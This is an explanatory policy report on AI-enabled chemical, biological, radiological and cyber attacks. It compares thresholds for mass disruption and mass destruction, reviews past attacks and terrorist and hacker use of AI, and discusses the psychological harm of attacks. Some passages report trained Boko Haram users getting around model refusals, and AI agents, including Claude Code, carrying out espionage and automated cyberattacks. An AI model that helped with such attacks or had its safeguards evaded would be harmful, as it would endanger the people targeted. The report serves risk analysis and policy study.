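# AI-enabled non-nuclear attacks: capability thresholds between mass disruption and mass destruction

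## What is the difference between mass disruption and mass destruction?

AI-enabled non-nuclear attacks are chemical, biological, radiological or cyber attacks in which the attacker gets part of the knowledge, planning or labour from an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Their harm could range from a few closed streets and no deaths to, in the worst case, a contagious disease that kills millions of people. Mass disruption is harm that consists mainly of fear, closures, contamination and cost, with few deaths relative to the number of people affected. Mass destruction is harm that consists mainly of large numbers of deaths or lasting damage to a society.

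Officials and AI companies often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN. Chemical weapons poison people, and biological weapons infect them or expose them to toxins that living things produce. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and nuclear weapons explode by splitting or fusing atoms. CBRN excludes cyberattacks, which break into or disable computer systems, but AI policies usually cover them alongside it. The grouping is based on how a weapon causes harm rather than how many people it kills, so it includes both the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway and the bombing of Hiroshima.

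### "Weapon of mass destruction" at the UN and in US law

The phrase "weapon of mass destruction" (WMD) originally referred to conventional aerial bombing. Cosmo Gordon Lang, the Archbishop of Canterbury, was the first person recorded using it, in 1937, after the bombing of Guernica. After Hiroshima, diplomats applied it to the atomic bomb. In 1948, the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments formally defined the term to settle which weapons fell outside its remit. The definition covered atomic weapons, weapons that use radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with a comparable destructive effect.

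According to TIME's *Armaments*, a short news item on the commission's debates, the US adviser Franklin Lindsay proposed a definition without a list of weapons. It would have covered anything able to wreck property and take lives "on the scale of a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake". Lindsay's definition would have judged every weapon by scale, whereas the commission's applies a test of scale only to weapons that had not yet been invented and includes the listed weapons because of their type.

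US criminal law went much further in that direction. Congress created the federal crime of using a weapon of mass destruction in 1994. The current text, section 2332a in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the US government's official edition of the criminal code, covers four kinds of weapon:

- any "destructive device", a term that another section of the code defines and that takes in ordinary bombs and grenades;
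- any weapon that someone designs or intends to kill or seriously injure people with toxic chemicals;
- any weapon that involves a biological agent, a toxin or a vector (an organism that carries disease);
- any weapon whose design is to release radiation at a level dangerous to human life.

The statute sets no minimum number of deaths or injuries and no minimum dollar amount. A threat, an attempt or a conspiracy can bring a life sentence, and a death only makes the death penalty available. Congress has also broadened the wording, replacing "poison gas" with toxic chemicals and their precursors in 1996 and "disease organism" with broader biological wording in 2002.

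Prosecutors have used this breadth. In 2013 the FBI's criminal complaint against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber described a pressure-cooker bomb as a weapon of mass destruction. The bombing was a terrible crime, but it killed three people, far fewer than a plague or an earthquake can kill. The four categories also do not include malicious computer code. The legal label may help a court, but it indicates almost nothing about scale, since it covers a grenade but not a cyberattack that shut down hospitals across a whole country.

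### "Weapon of mass disruption" and the dirty bomb

By the late 1990s, people who wrote about computer attacks had begun to replace "destruction" with "disruption" in the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". Eriksson (1999), in *Information Warfare*, used "cyber WMD" in this sense when reviewing an American debate in which commentators feared a massive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Eriksson, an analyst at Sweden's defence research establishment, expected defences to overtake such attacks as information technology matured, and he thought small, targeted "precision disruption" was the more lasting threat. He also noted that disruption may turn into destruction if the infrastructure under attack includes air traffic control.

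The standard case today is the dirty bomb, an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. It drew wide public attention in June 2002, when US Attorney General John Ashcroft announced the arrest of José Padilla on suspicion of planning such an attack and warned that a dirty bomb could cause mass death. Two physicists, Levi and Kelly (2002), disagreed with Ashcroft about the kind of harm. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* opens with an imagined attack that spreads radioactive dust over nearly 60 city blocks. Few people are hurt, most of them in traffic accidents as crowds flee. But residents refuse to return, property values collapse, several buildings have to be demolished, and the cost reaches tens of billions of dollars.

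That bill depends partly on how much risk the authorities will tolerate. Levi and Kelly compared two American standards of the time. The Environmental Protection Agency recommended abandoning an area if cleaning could not bring the added risk of death from cancer down to about one in 10,000. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian radioactive material, typically accepted about one in 500 over 50 years. Under the stricter standard, authorities would abandon far more of a city after the same attack. Evacuation and closure also prevent some cancers, so part of the disruption comes from keeping the death toll low. Nobody has set off a dirty bomb in an attack, so estimates like these rest on simulations and accidents.

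The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since adopted the phrase. Its *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*, a February 2022 fact sheet, calls a dirty bomb a weapon of mass disruption, not mass destruction. The NRC judges that most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill, and that the explosive itself would do more bodily harm. A nuclear explosion is millions of times more powerful and could spread radiation over thousands of square miles, while a dirty bomb could spread it over a few blocks or miles.

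The regulator and the criminal code therefore classify a dirty bomb differently. A dirty bomb contains an explosive device and may release dangerous radiation, so a prosecutor can charge its maker with using a weapon of mass destruction on either ground. The UN's 1948 list of weapons of mass destruction also includes it. Estimating the harm from an attack requires looking at deaths, injuries and costs rather than at these labels.

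### Why nuclear weapons stand apart

Nuclear weapons meet every definition of mass destruction, and some specialists have wanted to reserve the term for them. In *weapon of mass destruction / WMD / conventional weapon*, an entry on the word-history site Wordorigins, a writer who worked on arms control at the Pentagon in the early 1990s recalls that staff there tried to discourage the term WMD altogether because they considered nuclear weapons orders of magnitude more destructive than biological or chemical ones. That ranking is debatable for weapons that spread contagious disease.

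For AI, a better reason to treat nuclear weapons separately is that a chatbot that explains physics well does not give a would-be builder what they lack. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states can produce. Production takes large, specialised plants that are hard to hide from inspectors and intelligence agencies, and governments classify much of the design knowledge.

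Bajema and Zarka (2025) make a more general version of this argument in *Revolution or Evolution?*. In a year-long study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, they surveyed and interviewed weapons experts and held a workshop with them. They argue that an AI model can help directly with a step in weapons development only if the relevant knowledge already exists as data that a computer can process. It can help indirectly where machines already do the manual work. Biology has moved a long way towards both conditions, since companies now store genomes as files and share them over networks. Secret nuclear design work has left far less for a commercial model to learn from. AI may therefore save time for a state that already has a nuclear programme without making nuclear weapons accessible to newcomers, which is consistent with the heading of their section on nuclear weapons, "Efficiency,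 Not Accessibility".

Bajema and Zarka conclude that, overall, the combination of AI and weapons of mass destruction does "not yet constitute a revolution". This conclusion rests on weaker evidence, namely the judgement of experts, most of whom advise governments. Bajema and Zarka acknowledge that historical cases and good datasets are scarce. They published in September 2025, before the 2026 models existed, so newer tests could overturn their view of chemical and biological weapons. The argument about nuclear material is stronger, because even a much better model cannot supply plutonium.

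Radiological weapons stay within the subject, since a dirty bomb needs no nuclear explosion and none of the material that makes one possible.

### Uplift and dual use

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with an AI model than with the tools available without it. Even an alarming answer gives no uplift if it only repeats a page from a textbook the attacker owns. Suppose that 5 out of 100 untrained people can finish a difficult laboratory task with a search engine, and that 10 out of 100 can finish it with a search engine and a model. The uplift is five percentage points, which is also a doubling of the success rate, and a reader who sees only one of these figures may get the wrong impression.

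Uplift also depends on the user's existing skill. A model may be able to teach a novice basic skills, but it helps an expert only if it can contribute something new. Eriksson assumed in 1999 that serious cyberattacks would remain limited to people with both money and expertise. A model that can replace some of that expertise weakens the assumption, even if attackers still need money.

A material, tool or piece of knowledge is dual-use if it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Radioactive sources are an old example. Hospitals use them to treat patients, manufacturers to sterilise equipment, and builders to inspect welds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the states that share its work administer more than 22,000 licences for such material, and the commission judges that the vast majority of it would be useless in a dirty bomb. Regulators can therefore concentrate on the small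 dangerous part. With AI, the dangerous part is harder to separate. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the company that wants to repair them and the intruder who wants to exploit them, and removing that ability would take it from both.

### Four kinds of threshold

In this field, a threshold is a line that a law or company sets in advance to decide when something counts as dangerous enough to act on. Four kinds are common, and they measure different things.

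| Threshold | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity threshold | The amount of harm, in deaths, injuries or money, from which a law or policy calls an outcome catastrophic or severe | A statute might call an incident catastrophic from 50 deaths upwards |
| Capability threshold | The level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards | A company might add safeguards once a model can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal, transmissible pathogen |
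| Risk threshold | The probability of a given amount of harm | Aviation regulators limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour |
| Compute threshold | The amount of computation that goes into training a model | The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the three kinds of threshold that apply to a model before it has caused any harm. The Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But it is a poor measure of danger, because better algorithms can make a small model dangerous and a large model may have only harmless abilities. The Forum would use compute at most as a first filter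 to pick out models for closer study.

A risk threshold comes closest to what the public presumably cares about, which is how likely people are to get hurt and how badly. Aviation can use one because engineers have long records of failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable history of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Dual use makes the risk even harder to estimate, because the effect of an ability depends on what people do with it. Somebody must also decide how much risk to accept in exchange for the benefits, which no measurement can settle.

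Companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as a compromise. Evaluators can test a model's capabilities, and these are more closely related to danger than computing power is. The Forum concedes that such thresholds can miss the circumstances in which people use a model after its release. Its members also write and apply these thresholds themselves, so its preference calls for some caution. In February 2025, Meta took a somewhat different approach, which the Forum calls an outcome-based threshold. Meta starts with outcomes it considers intolerable, works out scenarios in which a model might help someone cause them, and then tests whether the model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

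Meta's approach makes explicit a judgement that every capability threshold contains. To call an ability dangerous, a company must decide which harm it is concerned about and roughly how large that harm has to be. "Help with a chemical weapon" could mean help with an attack on one room or on a whole district.

Two hypothetical AI models illustrate why the size of an attack matters. One doubles the number of novices who can carry out an attack that kills five people and closes part of a city for a month. The other is useless to novices but could help a group of experts turn an attack that would have killed five people into one that kills 50,000. Both models provide uplift, so a rule covering any significant help with CBRN weapons would apply to both. A rule covering only mass casualties would not apply to the first, even if its users did a great deal of damage over many separate attacks. AI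 can make attacks more likely without making any of them catastrophic, so policymakers have to decide whether greater likelihood, greater severity, or either one should trigger action.

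## What have non-nuclear attacks done so far, with and without AI?

Attackers have used nerve gas, anthrax, chlorine and malicious software, and most of the harm has been mass disruption. The table compares five such attacks or campaigns with two that used ordinary means: the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando and the hijackings of 11 September 2001 (9/11).

| Attack | Deaths | Injuries | Cost |
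|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | 13, or 14 with a victim who died in 2020 | 54 severe or critical, among about 5,500 hospital visitors | No agreed total |
| US anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | 17 ill, 6 of them with the more dangerous inhaled form | More than $1 billion |
| Chlorine bombs in Iraq, 2006–2007 | Dozens, from the blasts rather than the gas | Hundreds ill from the gas; number of severe cases unclear | No agreed total |
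| Islamic State's mustard agent, 2015–2017 | A few | Hundreds reported; number of severe cases unclear | No agreed total |
| NotPetya, 2017 | None confirmed | None confirmed | About $10 billion |
| Pulse nightclub shooting, 2016 | 49 | 53 wounded | No agreed total |
| 9/11 | 2,977 | Thousands | About $83 billion in New York City alone |

The American figures are the most reliable. The FBI attributes five deaths and 17 illnesses to the anthrax letters and puts the damage at more than $1 billion. One large postal centre in Washington stayed shut for about two years. The estimate for 9/11 comes from a New York business group, and Congress's audit office reviewed it in 2002. In the Tokyo gas attack, doctors rated 17 patients critical and 37 severe, while many of the others who went to hospital were afraid but had little or no exposure. The death toll rose to 14 when a woman left bedridden by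 the gas died 25 years after the attack.

Casualties from chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria are harder to count. After three chlorine bombs exploded in Anbar province on a single day in March 2007, the US military reported that about 350 civilians had fallen ill. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, later said that the blasts were killing people but the chlorine was not. Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, made mustard agent, which burns the skin and lungs. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed its use in the Syrian town of Marea in 2015 and thought it very likely that the agent had killed a baby. Iraqi officials reported further deaths and hundreds of injuries after an attack on the town of Taza in 2016.

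NotPetya, a program that wiped computers, started in Ukraine and spread around the world. The US and British governments blame Russia's military. A former White House adviser put the losses at $10 billion. That is only a rough estimate, but US prosecutors counted nearly $1 billion in losses at just three victims, including a hospital network in Pennsylvania.

In the first five rows combined, poison, infection and malicious code probably killed fewer people than one gunman killed at Pulse. Tokyo, the anthrax letters and NotPetya fit the definition of mass disruption well, but the chlorine bombs fit it less well because they worked mainly as ordinary bombs. Only 9/11 approaches mass destruction, and the hijackers used no CBRN weapon.

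### Bergen's argument from past failures

Peter Bergen, a national security analyst at the think tank New America, argued in September 2026 that this history shows how high the barriers to these weapons have been. His main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo attack. Aum had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and its own scientists, but when it released a nerve agent in crowded trains, it killed 13 people.

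Islamic State had even greater resources, with some 30,000 fighters at its height and the power to tax a population larger than New York City's, yet its mustard agent was weaker than what armies used in the First World War. Bergen also points to several extremists who tried to make the poison ricin in Britain, Germany and India but never used it. Skill apparently did not ensure a high death toll either. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a leading US government anthrax researcher, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters alone, though he died before any trial. The Pulse gunman, who had no training from a terrorist group, killed about ten times as many people as the letters did.

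Bergen concludes that groups with money, scientists and even territory could cause panic with chemical and biological weapons but could not build true weapons of mass destruction. This conclusion is a fair description of the past but weaker as a forecast.

Bergen discusses only four organisations with serious resources: Aum, al-Qaeda, al-Qaeda in Iraq and Islamic State. If each had a one in five chance of achieving mass destruction, all four would still fail about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If each had a one in two chance, all four would fail about one time in 16. Their failures therefore rule out near-certain success, but not a risk high enough to alarm most governments. The sample is effectively even smaller, because Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq.

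A low death toll can also understate the attackers' ability. Aum attacked in a hurry because it expected a police raid. Some of the anthrax letters included advice to take penicillin, so the sender may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible.

The known cases are also a biased sample, in two directions. They leave out groups that gave up before anyone noticed them, so terrorists as a whole may be less competent than the known cases suggest. They also include, as failures, groups that were stopped early and might have succeeded with more time. The 9/11 Commission found that a man spent several months trying to grow anthrax for al-Qaeda in a laboratory near Kandahar. The US invasion of Afghanistan in late 2001 interrupted his work, so nobody knows what he would have achieved with five more years.

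States have killed on a scale that terrorists have not. Poison gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. In 1988 the Iraqi government killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people with chemical weapons in the Kurdish town of Halabja. An accidental leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, more than ten times as many as the anthrax letters. These governments had factories, trained units and years to work without fear of arrest. Their record suggests that the weapons can kill on a large scale, and that terrorists fell short because they lacked an industrial organisation. AI would therefore have to replace much of that organisation, or make it unnecessary, for terrorists to kill on the same scale.

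Bergen warns that AI and synthetic biology may lower the barriers that stopped earlier groups, so he does not treat the past as reassurance. Many terrorists are educated enough to use such tools. In a 2006 study of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, he and a colleague found that more than half had attended university. He also cites Stanford scientists' announcement in August 2026 that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of which cause disease in people. But he accepts that such work remains highly complex and needs special laboratories.

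Bergen believes the danger is more than hype because AI executives are raising the alarm, whereas politicians raised it before the Iraq War. This is the weakest part of his case, and attackers' actual use of AI is better evidence. The executives know their models well, but they don't know terrorist groups especially well, and they benefit when the public thinks their products are powerful.

### Boko Haram's use of AI

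The most detailed account of a terrorist group using AI is a July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. According to HSToday's summary of her findings, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both of the movement's main factions used commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

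The former members said they had used AI to identify captured military equipment, repair weapons, refine explosive devices and review attacks that had gone badly. One fighter described an attack in which the group sent 200 men and lost 60. He said the group learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

Both factions set up special units to question the models and pass the answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access. Foreign operatives with ties to Islamic State brought laptops and trained selected commanders, and one session drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The models sometimes refused requests about weapons and attacks, but interviewees said that trained users could get around the refusals. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Juelich said that the group had adopted AI faster and more systematically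 than she had expected.

Her study is good evidence that Boko Haram used AI, but much weaker evidence of uplift. She did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Former members credited AI with more powerful bombs, but the foreign trainers may have brought other skills too. Much of the AI use that former members described also came before the strongest models of 2026, which are more capable but may also have better safeguards. This is true whether the interviews took place mostly in 2023 and 2024, as Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) reports, or in 2025 and 2026, as the Washington Examiner reports.

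Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but everything they described doing with AI was conventional. Each attack therefore falls below mass destruction, though conventional weapons can still kill an enormous number of people over many years. The UN Development Programme estimated that the conflict in north-east Nigeria had directly killed about 35,000 people by the end of 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. If AI makes each of many small attacks slightly deadlier, the additional deaths could outnumber those from a single chemical attack.

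### Individuals and small plots

People acting alone have used AI in a similar way. Las Vegas police said a soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel on New Year's Day 2025 had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. He shot himself, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives.

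Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), a press release from a London non-profit, reports more than 30 public cases in which people used AI for operational help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The organisation links these cases to more than 70 deaths, or a little over two per case. Many of these attackers could presumably have killed without AI, so the link does not mean that AI caused the deaths.

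*Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 a coalition of American state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards. The prosecutors were concerned about shootings rather than pathogens or nerve agents.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Hackers have used AI for far more of their work than terrorists have. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude Code tool to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them.

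Anthropic estimated that AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions per target. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could check, so the percentages depend largely on its own account. The known harm was stolen information, which puts the campaign near the bottom of the scale, although spies can later use stolen access for sabotage.

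Google's security researchers have since described several more cases. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* recounts one from the second quarter of 2026, in which an apparently profit-seeking hacker broke into a company's cloud systems and then let AI agents collect thousands of logins in under six hours. A person still wrote the prompt and the agents' instructions. Google also said that criminals had used AI to help find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw. Google worked with the software's maker to disrupt the criminals' planned mass attack.

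In November 2026 Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack. The hackers' AI system succeeded on its own but left conspicuous traces because it favoured speed over stealth, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). Its agents studied security updates, worked out which flaws the updates repaired and attacked sites with those flaws. The targets were French media, entertainment and education websites, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian news item that relays Politico's reporting. People still built the system and gave it its purpose. Earlier that year, AI agents connected to OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but apparently no criminal chose the target.

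Which attack was the first that AI ran autonomously depends on how one defines autonomy. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects published reports, lists 289 cyberattacks from January 2023 to mid-November 2026 in which somebody stated or credibly suspected AI use. It classes 25 of them as attacks that AI ran on its own, 67 as semi-autonomous and 197 as attacks in which AI assisted a person. The yearly count rose from 5 in 2023 to 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 by mid-November 2026.

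Some of that growth must reflect greater attention from security firms and journalists. The site grades the evidence as confirmed in 146 cases, but only 57 of the 289 were reported by two or more independent publishers. AI's role has also changed. The site recorded no cases for 2024 in which AI did the attack work itself rather than supporting tasks, but by November it had recorded 79 for 2026.

More automation has not yet made individual attacks much more harmful. None of the espionage and theft cases above has a documented cost anywhere near NotPetya's, and NotPetya's makers did not have today's AI models. Total harm could still grow through more frequent attacks, because one person can now run an operation that used to need a team.

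### Do terrorists want advanced technology?

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) argues that people exaggerate the terrorist threat from AI. The paper starts from the idea of affordance, or what a tool lets a particular user do, whatever its designer intended. It judges a technology's appeal to terrorists by its capability, availability and effect. Terrorists usually choose tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. The Provisional IRA, for example, found a deadly use for an inexpensive gadget sold to motorists.

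AI scores well on availability. The three scholars accept that it can speed up propaganda and research on targets, but they think it makes this work more efficient rather than providing new abilities. Models also produce false information, which is a serious problem for anyone following their instructions, and using them can leave evidence for the police. A chemical, biological or radiological weapon would still take a great deal of skill to make and use. The scholars also point out that, despite years of warnings, nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

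They also worry that overestimating the threat does harm, because governments that spend money and attention on an imagined catastrophe have less of both for knife and vehicle attacks. Fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Bergen also begins with that disaster, but he warns against assuming that an unfamiliar threat is improbable.

Juelich's interviews count against part of the sceptical case. Glazzard and colleagues described terrorists' use of AI for propaganda and recruitment as small in scale and low in impact, and cited another scholar's observation that jihadists had little operational need for it. According to Juelich's interviews, however, Boko Haram had already trained commanders and set up AI units. Glazzard and colleagues also noted that only 13% of people in Chad, where Boko Haram is also active, use the internet. Low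 internet use matters less if a few operators with laptops can answer questions for a whole organisation.

The evidence better supports their central claim, that Boko Haram used AI to get more out of the guns, bombs and small-unit tactics it already had. Nobody has shown that it acquired a new kind of weapon. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that her own research also pointed to practical help, such as surveillance and choosing targets, rather than futuristic weapons programmes.

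The main reply to the sceptics accepts that terrorists prefer easy tools. Byman and Subrahmanian, two scholars of terrorism and technology, describe terrorists as capable adopters rather than pioneers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, they expect groups to rely mostly on commercial and open-source tools and to exploit AI as it becomes part of everyday software, with "cumulative rather than revolutionary" results. The preference for easy tools therefore protects the public only while dangerous tools remain difficult to use.

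Broekaert and Clarke studied Islamic State's record of innovation for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. They find that AI makes the worst cases more severe but only moderately increases the harm from likelier uses, such as propaganda and planning. Small gains can still compound over time.

The two sides disagree more about which tasks AI will make easy than about which attacks terrorists prefer. Cyberattacks are carried out almost entirely on computers, so AI can take over one step after another, and criminals have already begun using it this way. Chemical and biological attacks also require physical work, and advice from a chatbot removes only some of the difficulty. If terrorists keep choosing what is easy, AI's first effect should be more frequent shootings, bombings and cyberattacks, as it has been so far. Terrorists would probably move towards mass-casualty weapons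 only if the physical work became easier too.

Outsiders might not notice such a move quickly. AI companies can see suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies hold classified reports, and researchers like Juelich hear from former fighters months or years later. Hersman has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine this information before a group attempts something worse.

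## How much harm does fear add, and how is it measured?

Attacks with poison, germs or radiation harm many people who are never exposed to the weapon. Some crowd into hospitals, and others develop lasting mental illness, avoid the attacked area or its products for months, or stop believing officials. Emergency planners call these people psychological casualties. The label can be unfair, because doctors often cannot tell a frightened person from a mildly poisoned one on the day of the attack, and going to a hospital is sensible while nobody knows how far a poison has spread.

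### The rush to hospitals

Besides the 54 severe cases in the Tokyo sarin attack, doctors classed 984 people as moderately poisoned, according to *What lessons can we learn from the Japanese sarin attacks*. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, gives almost the same figure. About one in five of the more than 5,000 people who sought help therefore had more than a mild case. Many of the other 4,000 had probably breathed in some sarin too, so they should not all be counted as merely afraid.

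*Sarin Poisoning on Tokyo Subway*, by Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues, reports that St. Luke's International Hospital saw 641 victims that day. Five arrived with their heart or breathing stopped, another 106 were admitted, and the rest had mild symptoms. The first sign of slight sarin exposure is narrowed pupils, which fear does not cause. In *The Tokyo Subway Sarin Attack*, Okumura, Suzuki and colleagues (1998) report that 135 of the 1,364 ambulance staff who went to the stations also fell ill, and they suspect vapour from the victims' clothes. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack*, a review of earlier studies, reports that 110 staff at St. Luke's fell ill as well. So for each person with moderate or severe poisoning, fewer than about four came to hospital out of fear alone.

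The crowd still made treatment harder. Ambulance controllers lost track of which hospitals had space, and some crews had to use public telephones to find a hospital that did. St. Luke's received more than two and a half times as many victims from a station three kilometres away as from the nearest station.

Far more people feared contamination than were contaminated after a 1987 accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia, which resembled a dirty bomb without the explosion. Two scrap collectors took a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic and broke open its capsule of radioactive caesium. Friends and relatives passed the glowing powder around for days. The authorities checked about 112,000 people, more than a tenth of the city, according to *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), the International Atomic Energy Agency's official account. They found contamination on or in 249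 people, and four died. About three-quarters of those who came for a check did so voluntarily because they were afraid of radiation, according to *Psychological First Aid in Radiation Disasters*, a US training course from the Radiation Studies Branch.

Of the first 60,000 people checked for contamination in Goiania, about 5,000 had rashes, vomiting, diarrhoea or similar symptoms, but none of those 5,000 was contaminated, according to *The Reality of Perception* (Petterson, 1988). The paper describes two periods of fieldwork in the city, one during the alarm and one about seven months after the accident. In *Reminiscences of Goiania Ten Years Later*, Carvalho, a psychologist at Brazil's nuclear energy commission who interviewed residents, patients and rescuers, recalls hearing from the first response workers that people had fainted or shown enormous blisters while waiting in the queues.

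Petterson considered the 5,000 his most important finding, but it doesn't prove that fear made them ill. Rashes and upset stomachs are common in any large city, and people who had them had more reason to join the queue. Most of the 5,000 also said their symptoms began before the news broke, which Petterson found curious. Fear of radiation could not have caused those symptoms, so either these people misremembered or many of them had ordinary illnesses.

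After the 2001 anthrax letters, thousands of healthy people needed preventive treatment because they might have inhaled spores. Officials advised 60 days of antibiotics for more than 2,000 postal workers in Washington (Jefferds, Laserson and colleagues, *Adherence to Antimicrobial Inhalational Anthrax Prophylaxis among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001*, 2002), 1,069 postal employees in New Jersey (*Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001*) and 1,114 people in Florida (*First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States*). That makes about 4,200 people, compared with 22 known infections in the whole country. It would be wrong to call them psychological casualties, since the drugs could save their lives.

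### Lasting mental illness

The longest record of sarin survivors comes from a Japanese charity that offered victims of the Tokyo attack a yearly check-up. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* (Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2020) analysed the charity's questionnaires from 2000 to 2009, five to 14 years after the attack. The questionnaire asked about flashbacks, avoidance and constant alertness, the main symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and gave a score from 0 to 88. Over the whole period, 35.1% of responses reached 25, the usual cut-off for a probable problem, with 28.4% among men and 43.3% among women. The overall share was 25.8% in the final year, but the researchers found no significant decline over time after adjusting for age and sex.

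These figures probably overstate illness among all survivors. Only 747 of the 6,213 survivors took part, or 12%, and people who still felt ill had more reason to attend. The questionnaire could also only screen for illness, not diagnose it, and the study had no comparison group of similar people who had missed the attack. Even if every survivor outside the study had recovered completely, roughly 260 people, or about 4% of all survivors, would have had lasting symptoms. The true share lies between 4% and 35%.

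The study also cannot separate the effects of fear from those of sarin. Between 60 and 80% of participants reported physical problems, especially with their eyes, and 78% still had tired eyes after 14 years. Sarin may have damaged their nerves, or constant stress may have made them notice discomfort that others ignore.

Survivors of ordinary bombs have rates of mental illness similar to those of nerve agent survivors. Three years after the 1998 bombing of the US embassy in Nairobi, 28% of the Kenyan civilians assessed by researchers had PTSD, and survivors of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing had a similar rate, according to *Problems and Needs Persist for Oklahoma City Bombing Survivors Many Years Later*. So there is little sign that a nerve agent leaves the average survivor more disturbed than a bomb does. The larger difference may be in the number of survivors, because a weak chemical attack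 in a crowded place exposes thousands of people and kills few of them.

Evidence on other weapons is thinner. A year after the anthrax letters, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention assessed 15 of the 16 adults who had survived an infection. Eight had not returned to work, and the group was much more distressed than the general population. *Five-year post-disaster mental changes* followed 18,741 pairs of mothers and children in areas with low contamination after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. It reports symptoms of stress and depression that lasted at least five years but weakened over time, though these families had also lived through a huge earthquake. *Short and long-term health consequences of the 2013 Sarin attack in Ghouta*, a 2026 study of Syrian civilians, reports no known earlier systematic work on the long-term effects of chemical weapons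 in that conflict.

Nationwide fear does not always have measurable long-term effects. Iraq fired 39 missiles at Israeli cities in early 1991, and Israelis put on gas masks because they expected chemical warheads, which never came. *Psychiatric Admissions and the Gulf War* (Granot, 1994) examined official records from 1990 to 1992 and found no statistical support for the idea that the attacks had caused extensive long-term stress. But hospital admissions capture only severe illness, so many people could have suffered at home without changing the figures.

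### Avoidance and displacement

In 2018 Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok against a former spy in the English city of Salisbury. *Public responses to the Salisbury Novichok incident* reports a survey of 500 people in the area. About 41% were anxious to some degree, but only 7% were highly anxious and 5% thought their own health was at risk. Nearly 19%, or 92 people, had cut down their visits to the city. At least 66 of them therefore did not think their own health was at risk. Cordons, closed shops and inconvenience may have kept them away, so a fall in visitors is a poor measure of fear.

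Within two weeks of the news of the contamination in Goiânia, the wholesale value of farm produce from the whole state of Goiás fell by half, according to Petterson, although the main crops grew outside the city and nobody found contamination in them. Prices for clothing and other manufactured goods fell by about 40%. Hotels elsewhere in Brazil turned away people from Goiânia, some pilots and bus drivers refused to carry them, and people in São Paulo threw stones at cars with Goiânia number plates. More than 8,000 residents obtained certificates stating they were free of contamination.

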